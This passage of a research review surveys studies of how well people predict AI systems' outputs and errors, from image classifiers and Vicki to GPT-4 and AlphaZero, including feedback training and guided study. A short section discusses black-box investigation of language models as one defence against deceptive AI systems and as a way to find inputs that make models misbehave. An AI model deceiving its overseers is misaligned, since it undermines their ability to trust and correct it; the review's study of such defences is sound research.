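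Neither the 74% nor the near-chance figures are the true rate of agreement. Dujmović and colleagues chose the rival labels by eye to be tempting, which would lower anybody's score. The results with all 48 labels are probably the fairest guide, since nobody picked the rivals to be easy or tempting. They show that people have a real but small ability to predict the model's labels, concentrated in a minority of images. People do well on a pattern that plainly depicts a chain-link fence, for example, but agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 patterns. These results fall well short of supporting Zhou and Firestone's conclusion that human intuition is a reliable source of information about how machines classify images.

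All these classifiers date from before 2020, so the percentages are now of historical interest. The effect of the answer options is a more lasting result, because any forward simulation test that offers people a short list of answers can produce a high or low baseline depending on how the researchers choose the wrong answers.

### When the system's behaviour is unlike a person's

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions about an AI system with predictions about a person doing the same task. In June 2022, 119 students in Zurich played 30 rounds of lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. They then watched between half and three quarters of each of 40 recorded landings and predicted whether it would succeed. An AI system had flown 20 of the landings and a human operator the other 20,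 and the researchers matched the two sets for success rate. People usually steady the ship over the middle and then descend, whereas the AI, a neural network that had learned by trial and error, tended to go outside the flags and slide along the ground towards the centre.

Students predicted the human's landings correctly about 67% of the time and the AI's about 58%. Guessing "success" every time would have scored 60%, though the students had no way of knowing that. Half the students knew which landings were the AI's, and this made no difference, so the lower score for the AI was probably due to its unfamiliar flying style and not to the students' attitude to AI. The students also didn't notice the gap, and when asked, estimated that they had predicted about the same number of landings correctly for both pilots.

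Students who landed the ship more often themselves were no better at predicting either pilot, but they were more confident that they had predicted well. This is weak evidence against the idea that skill at a task helps a person predict an AI system that performs it, because the students succeeded in only 10.5% of their own landings on average and few can have been experts.

### Asking an expert the same question

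An argument from 2023 applies projection to language models. On this view, a way to predict GPT-4's answer to an organic chemistry question is to ask an organic chemist. GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and as such models get better at predicting text, their outputs come closer to what a knowledgeable writer would have produced. Predicting a particular answer therefore depends heavily on knowing the subject and little on knowing how the network works internally. The argument was meant to hold roughly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5.

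An expert's answer will match the model's whenever both are right, so using it to predict the model's answer helps someone who doesn't know the subject. But this method doesn't show where the model will be wrong, so it is best tested on questions where models and experts differ.

One way people and models differ is that the model may be better at the task. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) asked people and language models to choose, from four options, the term hidden from a contract. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time, and Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was always right. A lawyer's answer would have matched the model's only when the lawyer was right, so in just under 60% of cases. GPT 5.4, which falls within the argument's time limit, was one of three models that scored between 88% and 97%. Lawyers' answers could match at most about 72% of the answers of a model that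 is right 88% of the time, even if the lawyers made every one of the model's mistakes. When a model outperforms the available experts, they can't predict its correct answers to questions where they don't know the right answer themselves.

Models and people can also differ on questions that have no single right answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Claude model questions from a 2019 psychology experiment about probability judgments and how people evaluate others who make them. The models' answers followed the human pattern overall but were more extreme. The median initial estimate was 80 among people, 90 for GPT-4o and 95 for Claude. On two of the rating questions, Claude gave the same answer every time. A person using projection would have predicted the direction of the models' answers correctly but underestimated how extreme they were.

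In Hong and Roth's counterfactual simulation study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right only 36% of the time. That is worse than tossing a coin, so they probably had a fairly consistent expectation that GPT-4 didn't meet.

However, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and a range of language models made similar mistakes on the same everyday reasoning problems. In a problem about soup, for example, both missed the correct completion, "colder". Changing a single word in some problems shifted human and model accuracy in similar ways. The mistakes were also highly consistent across language models. On problems like these, projection should predict even the models' errors, at least when the person predicting makes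 the usual mistake. Someone who reasons more carefully than most people would predict those errors less accurately.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted wrong answers to grid puzzles into seven categories and found that language models had much the same mix of categories as people, though effects of order were weaker and less consistent in the models. Even with the same mix, a person's own errors are little use for predicting a model's if the two make them on different puzzles.

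Experts may be more useful if they are asked to rate how hard a question is. Sehwag and colleagues asked scientists how difficult and how feasible it was to predict an experiment's result. Language models were more accurate on the items that the scientists rated as easier and more feasible, and the scientists' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. The scientists themselves got only about 20% of the results right. An expert may thus be poor at forward simulation and still be fairly good at failure prediction, provided that the model tends to fail on the questions the expert considers hard.

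### When human difficulty is a poor guide

Questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for language models, and Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied what people expect when the two differ. They measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, while the adults averaged 67%. But ChatGPT did about equally well at every level of human difficulty, failing around a fifth of both the problems that nearly everyone could solve and those that most people couldn't.

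The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten of the problems and state the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. They paid participants more for accurate predictions. On average, participants put the chance at 80%, close to ChatGPT's actual success rate of 82%. Their predictions for individual problems were much less accurate. These predictions fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. Participants who knew only ChatGPT's overall success rate could have made better predictions by giving 82% every time.

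Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. Their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT. The gentler slope for ChatGPT may largely reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics, rather than people projecting only half as much onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-taker had a slope almost identical to the one for ChatGPT.

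The same experiment tested how people generalise. Participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, then revised their prediction for another. They raised their estimates more when it had solved a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more when it had failed an easy problem than a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with their "ability model", in which the chance of success p(θ, δ) rises with a single ability θ and falls with the problem's difficulty δ. Solving a hard problem is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability.

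Judging ability by how hard the failed questions are for people works for students, and school tests rely on it. It doesn't work for a system whose failures are unrelated to how hard people find the questions. A teacher who sees a student fail 7 + 5 can reasonably doubt that the student can do calculus, but a similar failure by ChatGPT was almost no evidence about whether it could solve harder problems.

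Another experiment suggests that how an AI is presented affects how strongly people make this inference. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants gave a problem to either a person or an AI, then learned whether it was solved. The person solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. For one group, the AI had a name and typed out its answers, while for the other it was a plain "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group and 15% of the second chose the AI for both kinds of problem, while 55% and 73% chose the best policy.

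Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with a real chatbot that advises parents. They collected pairs of its errors that parents had rated equally useless, but one error in each pair was easier to understand as a human mistake. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable error than advice on baby food. One group of parents saw only the more understandable errors, and another saw only the stranger ones. In the first group, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% in the second, even though most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

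*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a newer experiment, found no such penalty. In it, 577 people used an AI system that made diagrams and got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong, on either easier or harder tasks. People used it less when it made more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The study measured use, whereas the mathematics experiment measured stated beliefs, and people may keep using a tool they think less of. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that mistakes on easy tasks always lower people's expectations more than mistakes on hard ones.

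### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured across many subjects how people infer from a model's answer to one question whether it will answer another correctly. They call the rule people follow the human generalization function. If b(x) is a person's belief that a model will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′) is that belief after seeing its answer to another question, x′, then the effect of seeing the answer is b(x | x′) − b(x).

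These beliefs came from people on Prolific, another website that recruits participants for online studies. Each participant first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised their estimate if it seemed relevant. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

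A pilot showed that most random pairs of questions produced no change in belief. For instance, people learn nothing about arithmetic ability from a correct answer about a television comedy. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used these pairs more often in later rounds. As a result, belief changes are far more common in the final collection of 18,972 examples than they would be among random pairs.

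People's inferences were fairly regular. Given two new questions and whether the model had answered the first one correctly, BERT could estimate whether people would change their belief about the second. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while a simple rule that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. BERT's estimates also imply that people react more to failure, with a 46% chance that they change their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

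These inferences can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus will probably trust it with single-variable calculus too. If this user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user of the first model who trusts it only with arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

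To test real models, the researchers scored the match between beliefs and results. For each question, y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and the score is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The number α sets the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. With α = 1, both kinds of error count equally, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more than 50% likely. With α = 99, the score suits a user who relies on the model only when at least 99% sure it will succeed. The researchers then rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. The table gives results for three of the eight models, with the user's threshold at the top of each column.

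| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. For example, people who saw Llama-2 work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could evaluate a basic arithmetic expression, which it couldn't.

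But the reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people gave it a better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The score was nearly the same for all eight models, and GPT-4 was only 1.3 percentage points below Alpaca, which scored best. The scores are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, so a gap this small could be partly noise. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability made people no better at recognising the questions it would fail.

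The participants in the earlier study had seen only one answer from an unnamed model, and it rarely affected their beliefs about other subjects. A series of answers may leave a more general impression. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) followed 240 people through 7,200 trials on several tasks. Their initial beliefs about an AI system's accuracy on a new task depended on how it had done on earlier, unrelated ones. Within each task, they changed their beliefs less than the evidence justified.

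### Beliefs about an AI system's ability

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at that general impression. In January 2023, 203 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The AI systems were language models chosen because their accuracy on each topic was close to that of the people.

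On average, workers who never learned any actual scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. The others saw the scores after each set and adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. Even after all 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues described these beliefs using item response theory, the statistical approach behind many school tests. It treats a score as depending on a − d, where a is the test-taker's ability and d is the difficulty of the questions. Researchers normally estimate both from actual scores. In this study, they also estimated them from the scores workers expected the AI to get, to measure how capable each worker thought the AI was and how difficult they thought the questions were for it.

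Kelly and colleagues then compared versions of this model to see which best predicted workers' later estimates. A version with a separate ability for each topic did better than one with a single overall ability, so workers did form some idea of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But they expected the AI's abilities to go together much more than a person's, although the true pattern was similar for both. The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias. As a result, workers underestimated how uneven the AI's performance was, even after 16 rounds of feedback.

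Another comparison looked at whether workers projected their own ability onto others. Their judgments of other people were best described as starting from their own ability and adding a difference. Their judgments of an AI were best described as independent of their view of themselves, though this description had only a slight advantage. Workers who found a set hard expected other people to struggle with it too, but expected this much less of the AI.

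This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants clearly predicted ChatGPT's performance from how hard the problems are for humans. Both results can be true if people consider how hard a question is in general but don't assume that the AI is about as able as they are. The tasks also differed, since one study asked people to predict a total score on 12 trivia questions and the other asked for a prediction about each mathematics problem. Neither study measured projection in the strict sense, which is expecting the AI to give the same answer you would.

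### Foreseeing the errors of language models

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players see a question, such as one asking for the capital of France, and enter the probability, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4 will answer it correctly. Carlini made the game because many people speak confidently about what language models can and cannot do without, in his view, knowing what current ones can do. The questions concern GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns that later models probably behave quite differently.

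The difficulty that the game illustrates persists. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests frontier models on tasks that look trivial to people, because models that can do very advanced work still fail some of them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the problem for users. A model may answer one question correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, with equal confidence, so knowing that it is usually right doesn't tell users when to rely on it. As its average accuracy rises, always predicting success becomes a very accurate strategy but never identifies an error.

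Much of the recent research measures people's impressions of models, and few studies directly measure how well untrained users foresee current models' errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that users tend to overestimate the reliability of language models' answers, and that style and length affect their confidence regardless of the answer's quality. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, note that people see language models write poems and answer intricate questions, and understandably but wrongly assume that they won't make mistakes in simple arithmetic. They propose measuring whether users can anticipate when a model is likely to be wrong. The more common measure, how well a person and a model perform together, also depends on the person's own skill at the task.

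What people have heard about a model can also affect how they judge it, even after they have used it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave 162 people three tasks to do with a GPT or Claude model. A page shown beforehand listed the model's name, release year and capability scores, but the model people used was often a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Their evaluations followed the description more than the model's performance. An untrained baseline can therefore depend on whether the researchers name the model. A version of Carlini's game with a current model, a recruited sample and a record of players' own answers would show how much people's predictions draw on anything beyond what they have heard about the model and what they would say themselves.

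## Practice with feedback

People who know little about a model can practise predicting it. In feedback training, they guess its output on one input after another and see the real output after each guess. The case that this raises the human baseline has three premises:

1. Untrained people predict the model correctly X% of the time.
2. After practice, similar people score Y%, which is higher than X%, on inputs they haven't seen before.
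3. The difference isn't due to easier inputs, a different selection of people, or a different answer format.

If all three are true, practice raised the baseline. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiments on Vicki, the 2016 visual question answering model, are probably still the most direct test of this argument.

### How workers practised on Vicki

The researchers chose seven common questions, including "Is it raining?", "What time is it?" and "How many people are there?" Each worker was given only one question and 100 photographs to go with it, because keeping the question the same makes it easier to notice patterns in the answers. The first 50 photographs were for practice and the other 50 for the test.

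After each practice prediction, workers in the feedback group immediately saw whether Vicki had answered correctly or, in the exact-answer task, what it had answered. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier photographs. They had none of this during the test. A comparison group went through the same 100 photographs without feedback. Failure prediction took about 10 minutes and exact-answer prediction about 24. Workers earned an average of $3, plus an accuracy bonus that averaged 44 cents.

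The study had 280 workers, but most were in groups that also received explanations, which made no significant difference. According to the 2017 paper, each condition had two workers per question, so each average in the comparison of feedback with no feedback comes from about 14 people.

Feedback raised accuracy at predicting failures from 62.66% to 75.75%. Accuracy at predicting exact answers rose from 21.27% to 51.11%. The table converts these figures to skill scores, which don't appear in the papers, using the formula given earlier.

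| Task | Comparison strategy | Accuracy of the strategy | Skill without feedback | Skill with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | always predict that Vicki is right | 58.29% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Exact answer | always predict "no", Vicki's most common answer | 13.4% | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Exact answer | predict Vicki's most common answer to that question | 31.43% | −0.15 | 0.29 |

### What the workers learned

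Someone who had learned only Vicki's most common answer to each question would be right about 31% of the time (last row of the table). For example, they would always guess "kitchen" for "What room is this?" and "dog" for "What kind of animal is this?" Workers with feedback did about 20 points better, so they must also have learned something about how Vicki's answers depend on the photograph.

That 20-point margin may be slightly overstated. The researchers took Vicki's favourite answers from a training set, and a different set of favourites might have scored higher on the test photographs.

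Some of the margin may also come from learning Vicki's vocabulary. One worker without feedback complained that time questions were tricky because Vicki could only round to the nearest number. The worker evidently expected clock times, but Vicki's answers were words like "daytime". A worker who knows this can predict many of the answers by projection, looking at whether the sky is dark and choosing Vicki's word for it, without any insight into how Vicki goes wrong. Vocabulary also matters a great deal because predictions must match Vicki's answers exactly. Another worker lost points by confusing "night" with "night time".

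But vocabulary can't explain everything. On "How many people are there?", the possible answers are obvious from the start. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that feedback taught workers that Vicki is bad at detailed counting and goes by the rough layout of the scene. A worker who practised on the time question noticed that pictures of food got "noon" or "morning", even when the meal was clearly breakfast and the answer was "noon". Also, the exact-answer task used random photographs, and random pairing in this dataset produces a question that doesn't fit the picture about 79% of the time. When a photograph has no umbrella in it, a worker has no answer of their own to the question about the umbrella's colour, and has to go by what they know of Vicki. (The proportion was probably lower for these seven questions, since it makes sense to ask of most outdoor photographs whether it is raining.)

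Workers seem to have learned quickly. They averaged 49.3% during practice, including their first uninformed guesses, and 51.1% in the test. If they had jumped straight from the untrained level of 21% to 51%, they would have done so after about three photographs. This estimate is very rough because there were so few workers, but it suggests that most of the learning took place well before the fiftieth photograph.

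The format of the practice mattered too. Another 14 workers practised on montages of 4 to 16 photographs to which Vicki had given the same answer. They guessed the shared answer correctly 68.7% of the time, far better than workers who practised on single photographs. In the test, where everyone saw single photographs, they scored only 41.6%, a skill of 0.15 over the favourite answers, so a high score during practice is poor evidence of a higher baseline. The researchers think that looking for what the photographs in a montage had in common kept workers from learning to read individual ones.

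### Whether the feedback caused the gain

The figures for untrained workers look reliable. In a separate experiment, 88 untrained workers predicted whether Vicki would be right on 1,000 question-photograph pairs with 59.88% accuracy, close to the 62.66% above. They were too optimistic, as they predicted success 75% of the time and Vicki was right on 62% of the pairs.

The second premise holds in a narrow sense, because the test used new photographs but the same question the worker had just practised on 50 times. The gain shows that people can learn how Vicki handles one question, but not that practising on a question about umbrellas would help with one about rooms.

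The design rules out several alternative explanations that would undermine the third premise. Both groups saw the same questions and photographs and answered in the same format. The comparison group also did all 100 items, so familiarity with the task can't explain the difference. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't report assigning workers to the groups at random, and people who choose or finish a task with a running score may differ from those who don't. The running score may also have made workers try harder. Neither selection nor effort could plausibly account for a 30-point gain in naming one answer out of 1,000, since a worker couldn't learn that Vicki answers "daytime" just by trying harder.

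The 13-point gain in failure prediction is less certain. If individual scores varied by about 15 points around the average, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of 14 would be about 12 points. Workers could also improve at failure prediction without learning anything about photographs, by noticing how often Vicki got their one question right. Suppose Vicki were right 80% of the time on four of the questions and 29% of the time on the other three, which would match its overall accuracy of 58% in the experiment. A worker who always predicted the more common outcome for their question would then be right 76% of the time on average, the same as workers with feedback.

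The papers don't give Vicki's accuracy on each question, but another of their results suggests that the workers did more than learn which questions Vicki tends to get wrong. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict Vicki's failures from the question and the photograph. The network could have learned this too, but it was right only 65% of the time. Unless it was badly trained, knowing the question probably isn't enough to reach the workers' 76%. Measured against the network's 65%, the workers with feedback still had a skill of about 0.31.

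### Programs and specialists

The same researchers built several other automatic predictors of Vicki's failures, to put the human scores in perspective.

| Predictor | What it used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off | Vicki's confidence in its top answer | 60% |
| Neural network | Vicki's five highest probabilities | 61.43% |
| People without feedback | the question and photograph | 62.66% |
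| Neural network | the question and photograph | 65% |
| Neural network | the question and a heat map of the parts of the photograph that influenced Vicki | 73.14% |
| People with feedback | the question and photograph, after 50 practice items | 75.75% |
| Neural network | Vicki's probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers | 81% |

After 50 examples, people did better than every program except the one with access to Vicki's full set of probabilities. The networks had learned from about 81,000 examples, but they had to cover every kind of question in the dataset, while each person specialised in one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explicitly draw no conclusions about whether people or programs are better at this. The 81% does show that Vicki's failures were more predictable than the trained workers' score suggests.

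Of the two specialists mentioned earlier, who had no feedback, the one who worked on visual question answering scored 80% and the other scored 60%. Two people are too few to support Chandrasekaran and colleagues' conclusion that familiarity clearly plays a critical role. Even on a full 50-item test, each score would have a margin of error of more than ten points. Still, the gap is in the direction expected if practice helps, and the 80% score suggests that there was room to improve on what workers achieved in ten minutes.

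### Feedback on later systems

Vicki is a decade old, always gives the same answer to the same input, and can only choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model can write anything, so the size of the gain on Vicki is weak evidence of how much practice would help people predict a language model. No published experiment appears to have used feedback to train people to predict the outputs of a language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest studies use older systems or a different task.

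Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to practise telling human text from GPT-4o's, with or without feedback. GPT-4o had continued hundreds of Czech texts from their first 500 words. In each of 17 trials, participants saw a short passage from GPT-4o's continuation and one from the original text, and had to pick the human one. Those who learned the correct answer after each trial were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, while the group without feedback showed no reliable change.

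The task resembles forward simulation with two options, except that participants never saw the text GPT-4o was continuing. They could learn what its writing generally looks like, but not how it responds to a particular input. At first, their main mistake was assuming that the more readable passage was the human one. Feedback reduced this habit but did not eliminate it. Without feedback, some participants stuck to a bad strategy and were wrong most of the time.

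*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) used Whisper, a speech model from 2022, to translate spoken French into English. For each of 16 passages, 45 participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, and a second AI model then used the resulting translation to answer a question. Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, minus a deduction for each sentence sent, and lost six points for missing a harmful error. To score well, they had to predict which of Whisper's errors would matter. Participants with intermediate or fluent French improved as they went along, but those with basic French didn't and tended to send more sentences to be safe.

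These results may mean that people need some knowledge of the subject to learn from feedback. But Han and colleagues sorted people into these groups partly by how well they rated translations during the same session, so the groups differed in their ability to spot errors as well as in their French. The study also had no group that practised without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from getting used to the scoring.

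A third study did test failure prediction on a language model, but it trained people by teaching them rules. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 questions, taught them written descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, then asked the same 20 questions again. Eighteen people got better at anticipating its failures. This is weak support for the argument about practice, because the test reused the same questions and there was no control group. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general-facts questions, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People had apparently applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Training can therefore make predictions worse on some inputs even when it raises average accuracy.

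The content of the feedback probably matters too. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, people learned only how many of 12 questions an AI system had answered correctly. Their estimates for the weaker systems were at first too high overall, but too low for mathematics and video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, including the two where they were already too low. The Vicki workers saw the outcome for every photograph, which gave them much more to learn from than a total score.

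### The case for long observation

Fifty photographs is very little experience. *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (Buck, 2022) argues that some people should spend months getting to know language models by watching what they do. It compares interpretability research to neuroscience, which studies the brain's internals, and proposes an equivalent of experimental psychology, which studies behaviour. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote the post and also worked on the next-token game described earlier.

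Such an investigator would write a lot of text with a model's help to learn its quirks and the extent of its knowledge. They would also run small experiments, such as checking whether it correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is", ideally on models of several sizes. They would change passages and watch how the model's predictions change, to try to find out where it relies on a shortcut and where its predictions reflect a broader understanding of the text. They would look for fairly natural text that makes the model behave very strangely.

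Buck expects this to help safety research. Interpretability researchers need to know which behaviours are worth explaining, and someone who has spent months with a model could tell them. The same person might be good at writing prompts or demonstrating dangerous tendencies in a mild form. They might also think of inputs likely to make a model behave badly, which developers could use to train it not to. The post recommends this as one of several defences against deceptive AI systems and warns against relying on it alone.

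These benefits all depend on long observation teaching people things about a model that newcomers don't know. The visual question answering specialist who scored 80% is a small piece of evidence that it does. Redwood's game is a reason for caution, because hours of practice barely improved players' guesses, although they were predicting human-written text rather than a model's behaviour.

The main objection is that experience may make people more confident without making them more accurate. Karny and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2026 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Participants predicted a chatbot's traits from its instructions, chatted with it for ten minutes, and then rated it again. On a scale from −1 to 1, their typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for a chatbot told to play roles. After two such sessions, participants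 given no extra information rated their own ability to predict the model 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale.

The increase in confidence was only just statistically significant. Karny and colleagues measured participants' errors against trait scores taken from the model's internal activations, not from what it wrote. One participant gave a chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy after a conversation in which its replies read as supportive but its activations scored as unempathetic on every turn. That participant may well have judged the chatbot's behaviour correctly despite misjudging its activations. The study is therefore better evidence that chatting doesn't reveal a model's internal state than that it doesn't help people predict outputs.

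Milička and colleagues provide clearer evidence of misplaced confidence, though on a different task. Participants without feedback were least accurate when they were most certain, and were right less than half the time in those cases, while participants with feedback were most accurate when they were most certain. The two groups were about equally confident on average, so feedback changed how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

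This suggests that black-box investigators should make predictions and score them, because spending time with a model may not correct their mistakes. William_S, a commenter on the post, proposed that an investigator could forecast what percentage of a model's responses to a prompt will have some property, then sample many responses and count. Buck agreed that this was reasonable but thought some of the suggested forecasts might be too hard and too general. Buck was more interested in simpler questions, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name that appeared 100 tokens earlier instead of 50. Researchers could give questions like these to both experienced investigators and newcomers, and the difference in their scores would show how much months of observation had improved the experienced group's predictions.

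## Guided study of a system's own choices

In feedback training, people learn only what the model answered on each input. In guided study, someone selects examples for what they show about the system, and participants see both the system's choice and its analysis, such as the moves a chess program expects to follow. They then work through new inputs without this help.

### Choosing the examples

Much of the research on selecting examples concerns agents, which are AI systems that act step by step, such as robots and game players. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in every situation. People can't review all of these situations, so *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows them a small set chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks those where the agent's choice mattered most to the outcome. *Teaching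 Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes lessons in which the demonstrations get gradually harder, students take tests along the way, and those who answer wrongly may get extra demonstrations.

Which examples work best depends on how people generalise from them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, considered two possibilities. People might infer what the agent is trying to achieve and work out what would serve that goal, or they might expect it to repeat what it did in the most similar situation they have seen. If M is an assumption about how people generalise, the best set T of k examples is the one that maximises

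ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where π* is the agent's policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that a learner of type M would reconstruct from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two are.

In computer simulations, examples chosen for one type of learner mostly worked less well for the other type. The researchers then showed 147 Mechanical Turk workers how an agent had acted in 12 or 24 situations and asked them to predict its actions in new ones. Some workers saw an agent moving around a grid, and others saw one choosing drugs for a simulated patient. People seemed to generalise differently in the two settings, and matching the examples to their way of generalising improved their predictions in some cases.

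### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

The most expert participants in a guided study were four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to the grandmasters.

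They treated an idea, or "concept", as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they started from a position where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves, since such a position may involve something AlphaZero learned late in training. They took the best line of play that the search found and some inferior lines. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's internal activations after t moves of the best line and of an inferior one. The concept is a vector v for which

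v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The best line must have at least as much of v as the inferior line at every step. When a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, which sets most entries to zero and removes irrelevant information. Other positions that satisfy the same condition then serve as further examples of the concept.

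Most of the vectors found this way were no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They looked for a version that understood chess but chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of a concept's examples. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved its choices much less.

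A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers measured how well they could rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human grandmasters' games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

In Lage and colleagues' terms, the student network is the assumption M about how learners generalise. A person may still not understand a concept that a neural network can learn from examples. In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that it is hard to know beforehand which concepts people can learn.

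### Teaching the grandmasters

The human study had three phases. In the first, each grandmaster had two hours at home to work through four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, giving the move they would play and their reasoning. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they had another two hours to solve new puzzles for the same concepts, without AlphaZero's lines. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase. They never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated, and they marked an answer wrong if it gave AlphaZero's move for the wrong reasons.

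The preprint reports the scores as percentages, and the journal version gives the number of puzzles each grandmaster solved.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

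The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16 puzzles. Either way, the grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

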